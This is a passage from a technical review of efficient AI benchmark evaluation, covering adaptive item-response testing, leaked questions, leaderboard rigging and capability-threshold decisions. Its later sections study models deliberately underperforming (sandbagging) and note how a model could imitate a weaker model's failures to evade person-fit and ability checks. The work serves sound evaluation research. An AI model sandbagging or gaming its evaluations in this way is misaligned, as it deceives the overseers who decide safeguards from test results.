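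Hiding some published scores and predicting them wouldn't reveal the problem, because those scores also average 66%. BenchPress's 4.6-point error and its reliability ratings both come from published scores, so they don't measure how far off the predictions are for results that developers chose to withhold. More published scores from the same developer wouldn't help if the developer selected them the same way.

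A predictor can be trained on artificial tables in which the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) included such tables in the training data for MatrixFormer, a neural network they present in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*. MatrixFormer beat a standard regression method on two tables of benchmark scores and lost to it on two others. This approach still requires a good guess about how developers decide which results to publish, and a wrong guess could add a new bias.

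Running a random sample of the empty cells is safer. If the predictions for the sampled cells are 13 points too high on average, the evaluator can subtract 13 points from the estimated average of all the empty cells. Augmented inverse propensity weighting makes the same correction with randomly chosen items, and it works even if nobody knows why the scores were missing. An independent tester with access to the model can do this without the developer's unpublished results. For future tests, evaluators can avoid the problem by assigning benchmarks at random in advance and publishing every result.

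## Adaptive tests replayed on recorded answers

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's answers so far, so stronger models get harder items. A random draw or a planned booklet instead fixes the questions in advance. Most of the evidence on AI models again comes from replay, in which the adaptive algorithm selects items and uses only the recorded answers to those items.

In these replays, adaptive tests outperform random ones most clearly with only ten or twenty items. With 50 or 100 items, random selection often estimates the full-benchmark score just as well.

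### The algorithm, step by step

The evaluator needs a pool of items with known difficulty and discrimination. The test then runs as follows:

1. Start with a provisional ability, usually 0, the average of the calibration models.
2. Calculate how much information each unused item carries at the current ability estimate, and give the model the item with the most.
3. Mark the answer and estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
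4. Calculate the standard error. Stop if it has reached the target or the budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Here is a pool of five invented items:

| Item | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| E | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Assume a standard normal prior, which counts as one unit of information. The standard error is then 1/sqrt(1 + total information), and the best estimate of θ is the value at which

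θ = sum over answered items of a × (result − P)

Suppose the model passes the first item, fails the second and passes the third:

| Step | Item chosen | Its information | Result | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | A | 0.56 | Pass | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | C | 0.78 | Fail | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 3 | B | 0.35 | Pass | 0.52 | 0.61 |

In step 2, item B's difficulty almost exactly matches the model's ability, but the item provides only 0.36 units of information. The test selects item C instead, even though it is too hard for the model, because its discrimination is much higher. The choice therefore depends heavily on discrimination, the item property that is hardest to estimate.

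A standard error of 0.3 requires 11.1 units of information in total. If the pool had enough items like A at every difficulty, the test would need about 18 of them.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, vary step 2 by drawing at random from the five most informative items, which keeps the test from relying too heavily on one type of question. Their test stops when the standard error reaches 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, but always uses between 30 and 500 items. Hofmann and colleagues tried a rule that stops the test when the standard error is smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Tests of one model on HellaSwag needed about 20 items at the beginning of its training run and more than 80 midway through.

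Adaptive testing can also take longer, because the model has to answer each item before the next one is chosen, whereas an evaluator can run all the items of a fixed test at once. The delay hardly matters for multiple-choice questions, but it could matter a lot for agent tasks that take hours.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues call their adaptive method Fluid Benchmarking. They tested it on checkpoints from the training of six language models, with 61 to 94 checkpoints per model and six benchmarks, and judged it by four criteria:

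- Efficiency is how well the test works with few items, from 10 to 500 per benchmark.
- Validity is how well a checkpoint's result predicts its rank on another benchmark of the same skill, such as MMLU for ARC. They report the average distance between the predicted and the actual rank.
- Variance is how much the training curve jumps around. They add up all the changes between neighbouring checkpoints and divide by the net change over the run, so a steadily rising curve scores about 1.
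- Saturation is whether the curve keeps rising. They use the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their results.

The table compares the method with random items, scored either by a plain average or by an ability estimate.

| Measure | Items | Random, average | Random, ability | Adaptive, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
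| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Steady rise (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Most of the gain in validity comes from the ability estimate, and adaptive selection adds almost nothing to validity at 500 items. The smoother curves come mainly from adaptive selection, which still makes them much smoother at 500 items. On MMLU, adaptive tests had higher validity and lower variance than random samples fifty times as large.

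Fixed subsets show the same pattern. With 100 items per benchmark, tinyBenchmarks came close to the adaptive method on rank distance (9.8 against 8.7), but its curves were five times as jumpy (30.5 against 6.1). This gives developers good reason to prefer the adaptive test when they want to know whether the last thousand training steps helped.

Adaptive selection also avoids faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

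None of the four criteria is the error in the full-benchmark score, because Fluid Benchmarking reports an ability.

### Ability errors and score errors

Li and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They calibrated items with an item response model that allows for guessing, using answers from more than 3,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and replayed adaptive tests on held-out models. They estimated scores with p-IRT from tinyBenchmarks, which combines the observed answers with predictions for the rest. The table shows average errors for adaptive tests that stop at a standard error of 0.1, and for 100 random items.

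| Benchmark | Adaptive items | Ability error, random | Ability error, adaptive | Score error, random (points) | Score error, adaptive (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.240 | 0.157 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.103 | 0.064 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.167 | 0.155 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

On TruthfulQA, the adaptive test cut the ability error by 38% but slightly increased the score error. It used half as many items, so it was still more efficient, but by much less than one would expect from the ability error alone.

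On WinoGrande, the conversion itself seems to be the problem. Simply averaging a model's scores on 100 random items gives an average error of at most 4.0 points, whatever the model's true score. Both methods in the table had larger average errors.

On ARC, Li and colleagues also tested models unlike those used for calibration. The average score error was 3.2 points with a random split. It rose to 4.4 points both when they held out every model of the Mixtral family and when they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones. The increase is moderate, but many later entries on this leaderboard are variants of earlier models.

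### A medical test with human calibration

In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran live adaptive tests instead of replaying old answers. They used 2,815 unpublished multiple-choice questions from a national examination for Chinese medical students. More than 40,000 students had answered them, so the estimates of the questions' properties are far more precise than a hundred AI models could provide, but they describe how hard the questions are for people.

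In a simulation with these items, reaching a standard error of 0.316 took 58 items with adaptive selection, about a third fewer than the 89 it took with random selection. The simulated test-takers followed the item response model exactly, so the reduction could be smaller in practice.

Zheng and colleagues then gave 38 language models both the full bank and a separate adaptive test. The adaptive tests averaged 37 items and took about 8 minutes, compared with nearly 7 hours for the full bank. Models of medium ability needed as few as 23 items, while OpenAI's o1, the strongest, needed 73 because the bank has few items hard enough for it.

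The abilities from the two tests correlated at 0.988, and the two rankings were identical. This match is closer than such short tests should produce. With a standard error of about 0.3, the correlation should be around 0.93, and two models with full-bank abilities of 2.25 and 2.24 should be ranked correctly only about half the time. Some individual results also look wrong. One small model passed 62.5% of its items and got an ability of −0.24, while another passed only 56.5% and got 0.36, even though most questions in the bank are about equally difficult. The table may contain an error, so the simulation is better evidence.

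### Graded answers and stopping when the order is clear

Summaries and translations usually get a mark between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) extend the method to such marks in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*. They keep the usual curve for the expected mark, μ, and assume that actual marks follow a normal distribution around it with variance kμ(1 − μ). When k is small, marks stay close to μ. Items are still most informative when the expected mark is 0.5.

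Their test stops when the ranking is clear, which can happen long before each model has a precise ability estimate. For two neighbouring models, the chance that model 1 is better is

Φ((θ₁ − θ₂) / sqrt(SE₁² + SE₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.3 and both standard errors are 0.3, the chance is 88% and testing continues. If both standard errors fall to 0.18, it is 97.5%, which meets a two-sided 95% criterion. Models far from their neighbours stop early. When a pair is still undecided, the next item goes to the model whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most per dollar.

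Balkır and colleagues replayed this on nine combinations of benchmark and marking method, each time ranking four held-out models with a budget worth about 20 items per model. The average Kendall's τ was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for random items with the same budget, which means that 87.5% of model pairs were in the right order instead of 81%. Random items did better on two of the nine combinations.

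A fixed subset of highly discriminating items reached 0.71, so most of the gain did not require an adaptive test. On models from three unfamiliar families, the fixed subset did worse than the adaptive test, with a τ of 0.63 against 0.76. It also ranked those models in nearly reverse order on TruthfulQA, though with only three models, one reversed pair changes τ by 0.67.

In the confidence ratings, 99% of the pairs called decided were in the right order, but half of all pairs were called ties, compared with a quarter when the researchers used all the data. After about 70 model evaluations per dataset, the test has saved as much work as calibration took.

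### Several abilities at once

An item response model for a benchmark collection that covers law, code and mathematics may need more than one ability per AI model. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) gives each AI model a general ability that affects its performance on every item, and three further abilities that matter more for some items than for others.

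The most informative item is now harder to define, because an item can measure one ability well and another not at all. The best choice depends on how uncertain we still are about each ability. If an ability has variance v and an item adds information I about it, the new variance is roughly v/(1 + vI). With I = 0.56, a variance of 1 falls by 0.36, while a variance of 0.2 falls by only 0.02. So after a run of coding questions, even an excellent coding question may reduce uncertainty less than an ordinary mathematics question. Krumdick and colleagues choose the item that most reduces the total uncertainty in their predictions for a set of target tasks.

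They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks, calibrated on 55 of the models and tested on the other ten. After 16 adaptive items, the average error was below 7 points on 112 tasks from which the new model had answered no items. After 128 items, it was below 6, an improvement of about one point. Adaptive selection no longer helped at the largest numbers of items.

Items also differ in how many tokens they take to run. A question about a buggy table can take 60 times as many as one about world religions. Choosing items by their value per token, using each item's average token count, cut the tokens needed for a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000, compared with almost 400,000 for random selection. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, whose token use depends on how long they reason, so the saving for current models is less certain.

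### Safety benchmarks

Adaptive testing looks promising for safety benchmarks, where many items get the same response from nearly every model. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. In each of 70 to 100 random splits, they ranked ten held-out models and compared that ranking with the one from the full benchmark. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to first reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and how well the same number of randomly chosen items did.

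| Benchmark | All items | Adaptive items | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

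Where the adaptive test reached 0.90, it used at least 80% fewer items than the full benchmark. Random selection also needs far fewer items than the full benchmark. On HarmBench, randomly selected items did slightly better than adaptively selected ones, and on AIR-Bench they did nearly as well by 50 items.

The adaptive test failed most clearly on SafetyBench. Random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after more than a quarter of the benchmark. A likely cause is that each split had only 19 models for calibration, far too few to tell which of the 11,435 questions discriminate well.

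Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured errors in the score as well as the ranking. They calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested the rest, using the same fitted curve to convert both adaptive and random results into full scores. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, scores estimated from ten adaptive items had 18 to 34% less error than those from ten random items. With 25 items, the error was 4 to 21% lower. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

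For the average of all eight benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, the adaptive test's advantage lasted to a larger number of items. With 25 items, its error was 22% lower than that of random selection, which needed about 55 items to match it. Beyond 100 items, the two had about the same error.

They also built three fixed 25-item tests, one for each ability they had found. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points and the rank correlation on held-out models.

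| Fixed test | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The fixed tests are easier to use because every model gets the same 75 items and nobody has to run an adaptive algorithm. The gain is large for refusal strictness and for ranking models on truthfulness, but negligible for contextual harm.

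### Why random items catch up

An adaptive test uses its most informative items first, so its advantage over a random sample shrinks as the test gets longer. Suppose that 50 items in a pool of 1,000 carry 0.56 units of information each and the other 950 carry 0.10. The best 50 items provide 28 units and 50 random items provide about 6, so the adaptive test's standard error is less than half as large. With 500 items, the adaptive test provides 73 units and the random sample 62, and the standard error is only 8% smaller. Spagliardi and colleagues give this explanation for AIR-Bench, which has few highly discriminating items.

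The adaptive test's lead shrinks because it runs out of good items, but that doesn't explain why random items sometimes do better. The adaptive estimate must also have an error that more items don't remove.

One source of such error is the difference between ability and the full-benchmark score. The score counts every item equally, including faulty and unusual ones that an adaptive test avoids. If a model does unexpectedly well or badly on those items, its ability estimate can be accurate while its predicted score is wrong. For example, suppose a model's true score is 70%, and an adaptive test halves the sampling error but adds a bias of 5 points. With ten items, its typical error is 8.8 points, compared with 14.5 for a random sample. The two errors are equal at 63 items, and at 100 items the random sample has the smaller error, at 4.6 points compared with 5.5.

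The ability scale also stretches differences between high scores. On Anthropic Red Team, safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to abilities nearly five units apart. A test can separate such models well by ability while adding little to what we know about their scores.

The stated standard error can also be too small because the test chooses items whose discrimination is overestimated. Even with regularisation, the items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues picked for high discrimination kept only 68 to 76% of it in a second group of models. Since information grows with the square of discrimination, such items provide only 46 to 58% of the information calculated for them. The true standard error is then 1.3 to 1.5 times the stated one, so a test that stops at a stated standard error of 0.3 has a true one of about 0.4.

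The results of Li and colleagues fit this pattern on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. With a true standard error of 0.1, the average ability error would be about 0.08. It was 0.157 on HellaSwag and 0.155 on WinoGrande, but 0.064 on TruthfulQA. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 with 41 items on HellaSwag would take an average of 2.4 units of information per item, which requires a discrimination of at least 3.1.

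Related items could also explain part of that gap, because the standard error assumes local independence. Let r be the average correlation between what is left over on two items, the result minus P. For n items with information I each, the true information is then

nI / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.02 and 50 items, that is half of what the test counts, and the true standard error is 1.4 times the stated one. However many items the test adds, it can never provide more information than 50 independent items would. A correlation of 0.02 is easy to overlook. Zheng and colleagues checked that no pair of their items had a leftover correlation above 0.20 among the students, but a much smaller average correlation would still make the stated standard error too small.

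Adaptive selection can make this worse. If a benchmark has many near-duplicate items, models that pass one tend to pass the others, so the fitted ability may partly reflect performance on that cluster, and the cluster's items will look highly discriminating. A plain random sample is safer because its standard error for the full-benchmark score is valid however the items are related.

Making the test spread its choices across levels of difficulty can help. On SafetyBench, Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets by minimising the standard error over the calibration models. At the largest size they tried, the unrestricted version had a rank correlation of 0.82. Drawing equally from four bands of difficulty raised this to 0.91, but random items reached 0.97. Li and colleagues recommend balancing the subjects as well. An evaluator who needs an unbiased score can instead use the adaptive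 method of Wu, Nair and Candès.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay uses one recorded answer per item. In a live test, the model's answer to an early question can vary from run to run, which can change the questions it gets afterwards. Two live tests of the same model can therefore differ more than you would expect from a replay.

A replay also can't include models that don't exist yet. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model solved get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test would soon be giving a much stronger new model those items, and could not rank them by difficulty. Like Ndzomga, they recommend regular refitting.

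Changing the items causes a similar problem. If a benchmark's maintainer rewords a question, fixes its answer key or replaces it, the old answers no longer show how difficult it is. A question's difficulty can also change when its text doesn't, for example when developers start training models on that kind of task. An evaluator can check for both problems by adding randomly chosen items to the adaptive test and comparing the model's results on them with the predictions. With 100 random items, an average gap of ten points would be hard to explain by chance.

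## Leaked questions, gaming and deliberate underperformance

The methods so far rely on a model's answers reflecting its ability. But a model may answer a question correctly only because it saw it in training, or may deliberately get it wrong. Asking fewer questions solves neither problem, but how an evaluator picks them affects how much a developer can gain by preparing for them.

### What a subset does to leaked questions

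Suppose a model would score 60% on a benchmark of 14,000 items, and it then memorises the answers to 100 of them. If those 100 are as hard as the rest on average, it would have answered 60 correctly anyway, so it gains 40 correct answers and its full-benchmark score rises by about 0.3 percentage points. But if those 100 items are a fixed public subset that evaluators use to estimate every model's full score, the model scores 100% and the estimate is 40 points too high.

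Secret random draws remove almost all of this gain. A random set of 100 items contains, on average, less than one item from the memorised list, so the expected gain is again 0.3 points. The model would have to memorise 1,750 items to raise its expected score on secret draws from 60% to 65%, compared with 13 items for the public list.

The evaluator has to keep the draw secret until the model's training is finished and make a new draw for each test. A developer whose servers run the model can record the questions and find the answers later, so a private subset that never changes is fully exposed after one test. If each test uses a new random draw of 100 questions, the developer will have seen 30% of the pool after 50 tests and half after about 97.

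Drawing items at random doesn't correct for leaks in the pool. If 20% of the items have leaked, and the model passes all of those and 60% of the others, it scores 68% on the full benchmark instead of 60%. A random subset contains the same share of leaked items on average, so its score is also inflated by eight points on average. Estimation error is the difference between the subset score and the full-benchmark score, so a replay can show almost no error when both are eight points too high.

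Other ways of finding leaks also have limits. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that searching for copies of the questions requires the training data, which most developers don't publish. Tests based on the probability a model assigns to a text do barely better than chance in fair comparisons. Benchmark authors can look for a unique marker in later models, but only if they hid it in their data before release. Braun's own method, which looks for signs of familiarity in a model's internal activity, found no contamination even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

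A more direct check is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones. GSM1k is such a set for GSM8K, matched on the share of people who solve the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers. A model that does much better on the old questions has probably seen some of them. Detecting an eight-point gap four times out of five takes about 560 questions in each set, so a 100-item test is too short for this check.

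### Leaked items in the calibration data

Leaks also distort the estimated item properties, making items look easier and less discriminating than they are. Suppose 30% of the calibration models have memorised an item, regardless of their ability. The chance of a correct answer then rises from P to 0.3 + 0.7P, which has the same shape as a guessing floor of 0.3. If the item really has a = 1.5 and b = 0, models with an ability of −0.61 pass it half the time, and the curve there is only as steep as for an item with a = 0.86.

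Memorisation may also depend on ability. Newer models tend to be stronger, and copies of an old benchmark have had more time to get into their training data. If mostly strong models have memorised an item, the gap between strong and weak models on that item widens, and it looks more discriminating than it is. An adaptive test would then select it more often.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, on the assumption that text on the web is likely to end up in training data. They found 45% of the sampled MMLU questions and 47% of those from TruthfulQA, but almost none from HellaSwag. The true shares are probably higher, because the searches missed many questions that human annotators could find.

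They estimated from ten models' answers that the questions they found online had an average difficulty of −0.31, against −0.11 for the rest. They also conclude that the online questions are less discriminating, but their own estimates of average discrimination are slightly higher for those questions (1.32) than for the rest (1.27), and ten models are too few to settle this.

Memorisation may not be why the models found the online questions easier. On MMLU they got 85% of the online questions right and 75% of the rest, but on eight of the 12 benchmarks they did somewhat worse on the online questions. Many of the online copies were on flashcard and tutoring sites, which may favour easier material. Removing the online questions did not change the ranking of the ten models, so any score inflation seems to have been similar across them.

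### Why adaptive tests wear out their best items

An adaptive test without limits gives the same few highly informative items to every model of similar ability. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) describes this as a security problem in human exams, because people can memorise the small set of items and pass it on.

Test designers measure the problem with two numbers. An item's exposure rate is the share of tests in which it appears. The overlap rate, as *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim* (2017) defines it, is the average share of items that two test-takers have in common. If each test takes J items from a pool of N, and S² is the variance of the exposure rates, the overlap rate is

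J/N + S² × N/J

If tests of 50 items use all the items in a pool of 1,000 equally, the overlap between two tests averages 5%. If 100 popular items each appear in 40% of the tests, they fill 40 of the 50 places on average, and the overlap rises to 32%. A leak of those 100 items would compromise 10% of the pool but 80% of a typical test.

Li and colleagues report overlap rates of 13 to 24% for their adaptive test of language models, even though it chooses at random among the five most informative items. They also report average exposure rates below 12% and conclude that the risk of memorisation is low. The average is weak evidence, because over a whole pool it always equals the test length divided by the pool size, however unevenly the test uses the items. Li and colleagues also found that shorter tests relied more heavily on the most informative items.

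Memorised items also bias an adaptive test more than a fixed one, because each pass leads to harder items. Suppose a model with a true ability of 0 takes a long adaptive test with plenty of items at every difficulty, all with a = 1.5. The ability estimate settles where the model passes half of its items. If it has memorised 20% of the items it gets, the estimate settles at 0.34, the difficulty at which it passes 37.5% of the others. With 40% memorised, the estimate settles at 1.07. On a fixed set of items of difficulty 0, the same shares raise the estimate to only 0.27 and 0.56. If the model has memorised more than half of the items it gets, the adaptive estimate keeps rising until the pool runs out of harder items.

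### Exposure limits and rotating pools

Tests for people usually limit how often each item can appear. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) describes the Sympson-Hetter method, in which each item the selection rule picks must also pass a random filter. If the rule would pick an item in 60% of tests and the limit is 20%, the filter lets it through a third of the time. When the filter blocks an item, the test moves on to the next best one. Designers set the filters by repeated simulation, because blocking one item makes the rule pick others more often. According to the survey, the method may do little to increase the use of items that rarely appear.

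The adaptive design for the PISA school survey in *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA* adds randomness early in the test, when the ability estimate is still poor. Each unused item gets the weight

(1 − s)R + sI

where I is the item's information, R is a random number between zero and the highest information of any unused item, and s is the share of the test already completed. The test gives the item with the highest weight. At the start the choice is completely random. If only two items are left to choose from, and one carries half as much information as the other, the weaker one wins 38% of the time after a fifth of the test and never after two thirds.

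*Conducting simulation studies for computerized adaptive testing using SimulCAT* warns that test-takers of similar ability may see an item far more often than its overall exposure rate suggests, so a limit on the overall rate can miss this heavy exposure. If 15 of 100 tested models are frontier models and only those 15 get a particular hard item, its exposure rate is 15%, within a 20% limit. Counting exposure by developer would make more sense, because a developer can collect the questions from all its models' tests.

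Another approach is to divide a master pool into smaller pools with similar content and statistical properties and rotate them among testing sites, as Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden (2004) do in *Constructing rotating item pools for constrained adaptive testing*. Because each small pool has fewer good items, the test also has to draw on items it would otherwise underuse. Barrada, Olea and Abad (2008), in *Rotating item banks versus restriction of maximum exposure rates*, compared rotation with Sympson-Hetter limits in simulated banks of 2,100 items, which they split into two to seven parts. Rotation did slightly better on measurement error and overlap considered together.

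Studies of human tests generally find that these methods reduce precision only slightly. *Multiple maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* (2009), which tested limits that change during the test, reports a more balanced use of items with little or no loss of accuracy. The loss depends on how many good items the pool has, and it could be much larger for AI benchmarks. In the earlier example, only 50 of the pool's 1,000 items are highly informative. A 50-item test with no limits uses all of these good items and has a standard error of 0.19. With five rotating pools, each test gets only ten good items, and the standard error rises to 0.32. A 20% exposure limit has about the same effect, because each good item can appear in only one test in five. If the pool had 250 good items, neither method would reduce precision.

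### How much training it takes to top a leaderboard

Leaks can be accidental, but a developer can also train a model on benchmark tasks to move it up a leaderboard. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks that would take. It assumes that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and leaves its scores on other tasks unchanged.

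To catch the leader on a leaderboard that uses the plain average, a model needs a total gain equal to its gap multiplied by the number of tasks. A model that trails by 10 points over 57 subjects needs 570 points in total. If it scores 50% on many of the subjects, it can gain 50 points on each, so training on the test questions for 12 of them is enough.

Other ways of combining the scores make this harder. Mean win rate takes the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task and averages it over the tasks. If a model beats 90% of the others on a task, it can gain only about ten points there, however low its score is. Pairwise majority requires the winner to match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks.

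Gordienko and colleagues calculated this for each of 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and each of 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how many tasks the median model would have to train on.

| How the leaderboard combines scores | MMLU, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
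| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Models near the top need much less training to take the lead. Under the plain average, two of the 22 MMLU models could overtake the existing leader by training on five subjects or fewer. The assumptions also favour the developer, because real training on leaked data may raise scores only partly and can make other tasks worse. Mean win rate also has a drawback, because adding or removing other models can change the order of two models whose own scores stay the same. Partly for this reason, one HELM leaderboard switched to average scores in 2025.

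A developer needs less of this kind of training when the shortlist of tasks is public. If the leaderboard used only ten known subjects and the median share stayed at 28%, training on three would be enough. If evaluators draw the ten subjects in secret after training, the developer has to prepare for a similar share of all 57.

This calculation doesn't show how often developers train for benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such training in the data behind the Epoch index. They compared nine benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score with ten on which none had, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups were of similar difficulty. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group. On average, the estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier.

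To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the gap each time. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the gap was not significant, but with only 19 benchmarks the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. Published scores are also a poor guide to which benchmarks developers optimised for, because a developer can report a benchmark without training for it or train for one without reporting it.

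### Person-fit statistics

Models can also score too low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Using a random subset doesn't help with this either, because a model that holds back on the full benchmark will, on average, score just as low on the subset. The pattern of right and wrong answers may still reveal sandbagging. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable that pattern is for a test-taker of the estimated ability.

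The usual version, l_z, starts with the log-probability of the answers:

l = (sum of ln P over passed items) + (sum of ln(1 − P) over failed items)

It then subtracts the expected value of l and divides by the standard deviation of l. The expected value is the sum of P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P) over all items, and the variance is the sum of P(1 − P)(ln(P/(1 − P)))². A strongly negative l_z means the pattern is improbable.

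Suppose a model takes ten easy items that it should pass 90% of the time and ten hard items that it should pass 10% of the time. If it passes nine easy items and one hard one, l_z is 0. If it passes eight easy and two hard, l_z is −1.5, and if it passes six easy and four hard, l_z is −4.5. The model passes ten items in all three cases, so its estimated ability is the same if the items have equal discrimination.

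The formula also shows that adaptive tests are poorly suited to this check. An adaptive test tends to select items with P near 0.5, and when P is exactly 0.5, a pass and a failure have the same log-probability, so the item contributes nothing to l_z. Items with a pass chance of about 8% or 92% contribute most to the variance of l_z, but they carry less than a third as much information about ability as well-matched items with the same discrimination. An evaluator who wants both a short test and a person-fit check therefore has to add some items that are clearly too easy or too hard for the model.

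### The test on 192 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried person-fit analysis on 196 HarmBench items, using models instructed to change their behaviour on the test. These models refused harmful requests more often than usual, which raises a HarmBench score. The researchers call this sandbagging because the model hides its normal behaviour, but it differs from deliberately failing a test of ability.

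They flagged a run if its l_z was below −0.87, as it was for 10% of 171 ordinary models. The table shows how often this rule detected the three kinds of changed behaviour.

| Where the behaviour changed | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's weakest category | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Only on items with a particular feature | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| On every item | 11 of 31 | 35% |

With so few runs, the 90% figure has a 95% range of roughly 74 to 98%. The statistic misses most uniform changes because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks much like one that is naturally strict. A shorter test did about as well. In one version of the experiment, the statistic detected all 11 runs with a change in one category using 100 items, and ten of them using all 196.

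The ability check, which is meant to catch uniform changes, estimates each model's ability again from 40 items and flags the run if the result differs from an earlier estimate by more than the smallest gap that 40 items can reliably detect. Uniform changes moved the estimate by a median of 1.69 units, and selective ones by only 0.24 to 0.35. The ability check flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and using both checks raised detection to 94–97% for every kind of change.

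They don't give a false-alarm rate for the combination. If each check wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models and the errors were independent, the two together would wrongly flag 19%. Even person-fit alone would produce many false alarms when sandbagging is rare. If five of 100 models sandbag selectively, it would catch almost all five but also flag nine or ten honest ones. A flag therefore justifies testing the model again but doesn't prove that it sandbagged. The ability check also needs an honest earlier result, which a new model doesn't have, and an ordinary update can shift a model's ability.

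A developer could also give evaluators a different model from the one its customers use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a 40-item ability test could distinguish 99.5% of model pairs on at least one of their eight benchmarks. The other 41 pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 items, so comparing new answers with stored ones can tell them apart. In a trial with 500 items per model, this method identified 13 of 14 models. The evaluator has to allow for normal variation, however. On TruthfulQA, where small changes in wording can change the mark, a model's results typically differed from its earlier ones on 25% of items. The evaluator also has to reuse old questions, and so loses the protection of a new secret draw.

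Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to evade detection. They expect models that vary their answers strategically to be harder to detect than models instructed to underperform. A model that deliberately failed the same items as a weaker model would have a normal person-fit value, and the ability check couldn't detect it either without an earlier honest result.

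## Decisions about dangerous-capability thresholds

An undetected ability matters most when a test result determines how carefully a company has to handle a model. Developers and regulators set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability (in biology or hacking, for example) at which they require stronger safeguards. The evaluator needs to know whether a model is above or below the threshold and may not need its exact score. Ten questions can be enough to tell if the model is far below the threshold, but even a full benchmark may be too short if it is just below.

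### Ruling a capability out

Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least 60% of a large class of dangerous tasks. A new model solves 25 of 50 randomly chosen tasks. Its score of 50% is below the threshold, but a model that can solve 60% of the whole class would score 50% or lower about one time in ten.

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest true rate at which a result this low would occur 5% of the time. The bound is 62% for 25 out of 50, which is too high for the evaluator to rule out the capability, but 56% for 100 out of 200, which is low enough to rule it out.

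The 50-task result doesn't show that the model has the capability either, since the corresponding lower bound is 38%. The decision about safeguards therefore depends on how the company treats inconclusive results. If it adds safeguards unless a test rules the capability out, it has a reason to pay for a longer test. If it adds them only when a test demonstrates the capability, it can release the model without them after a score of 25 out of 50, and it benefits from keeping tests short.

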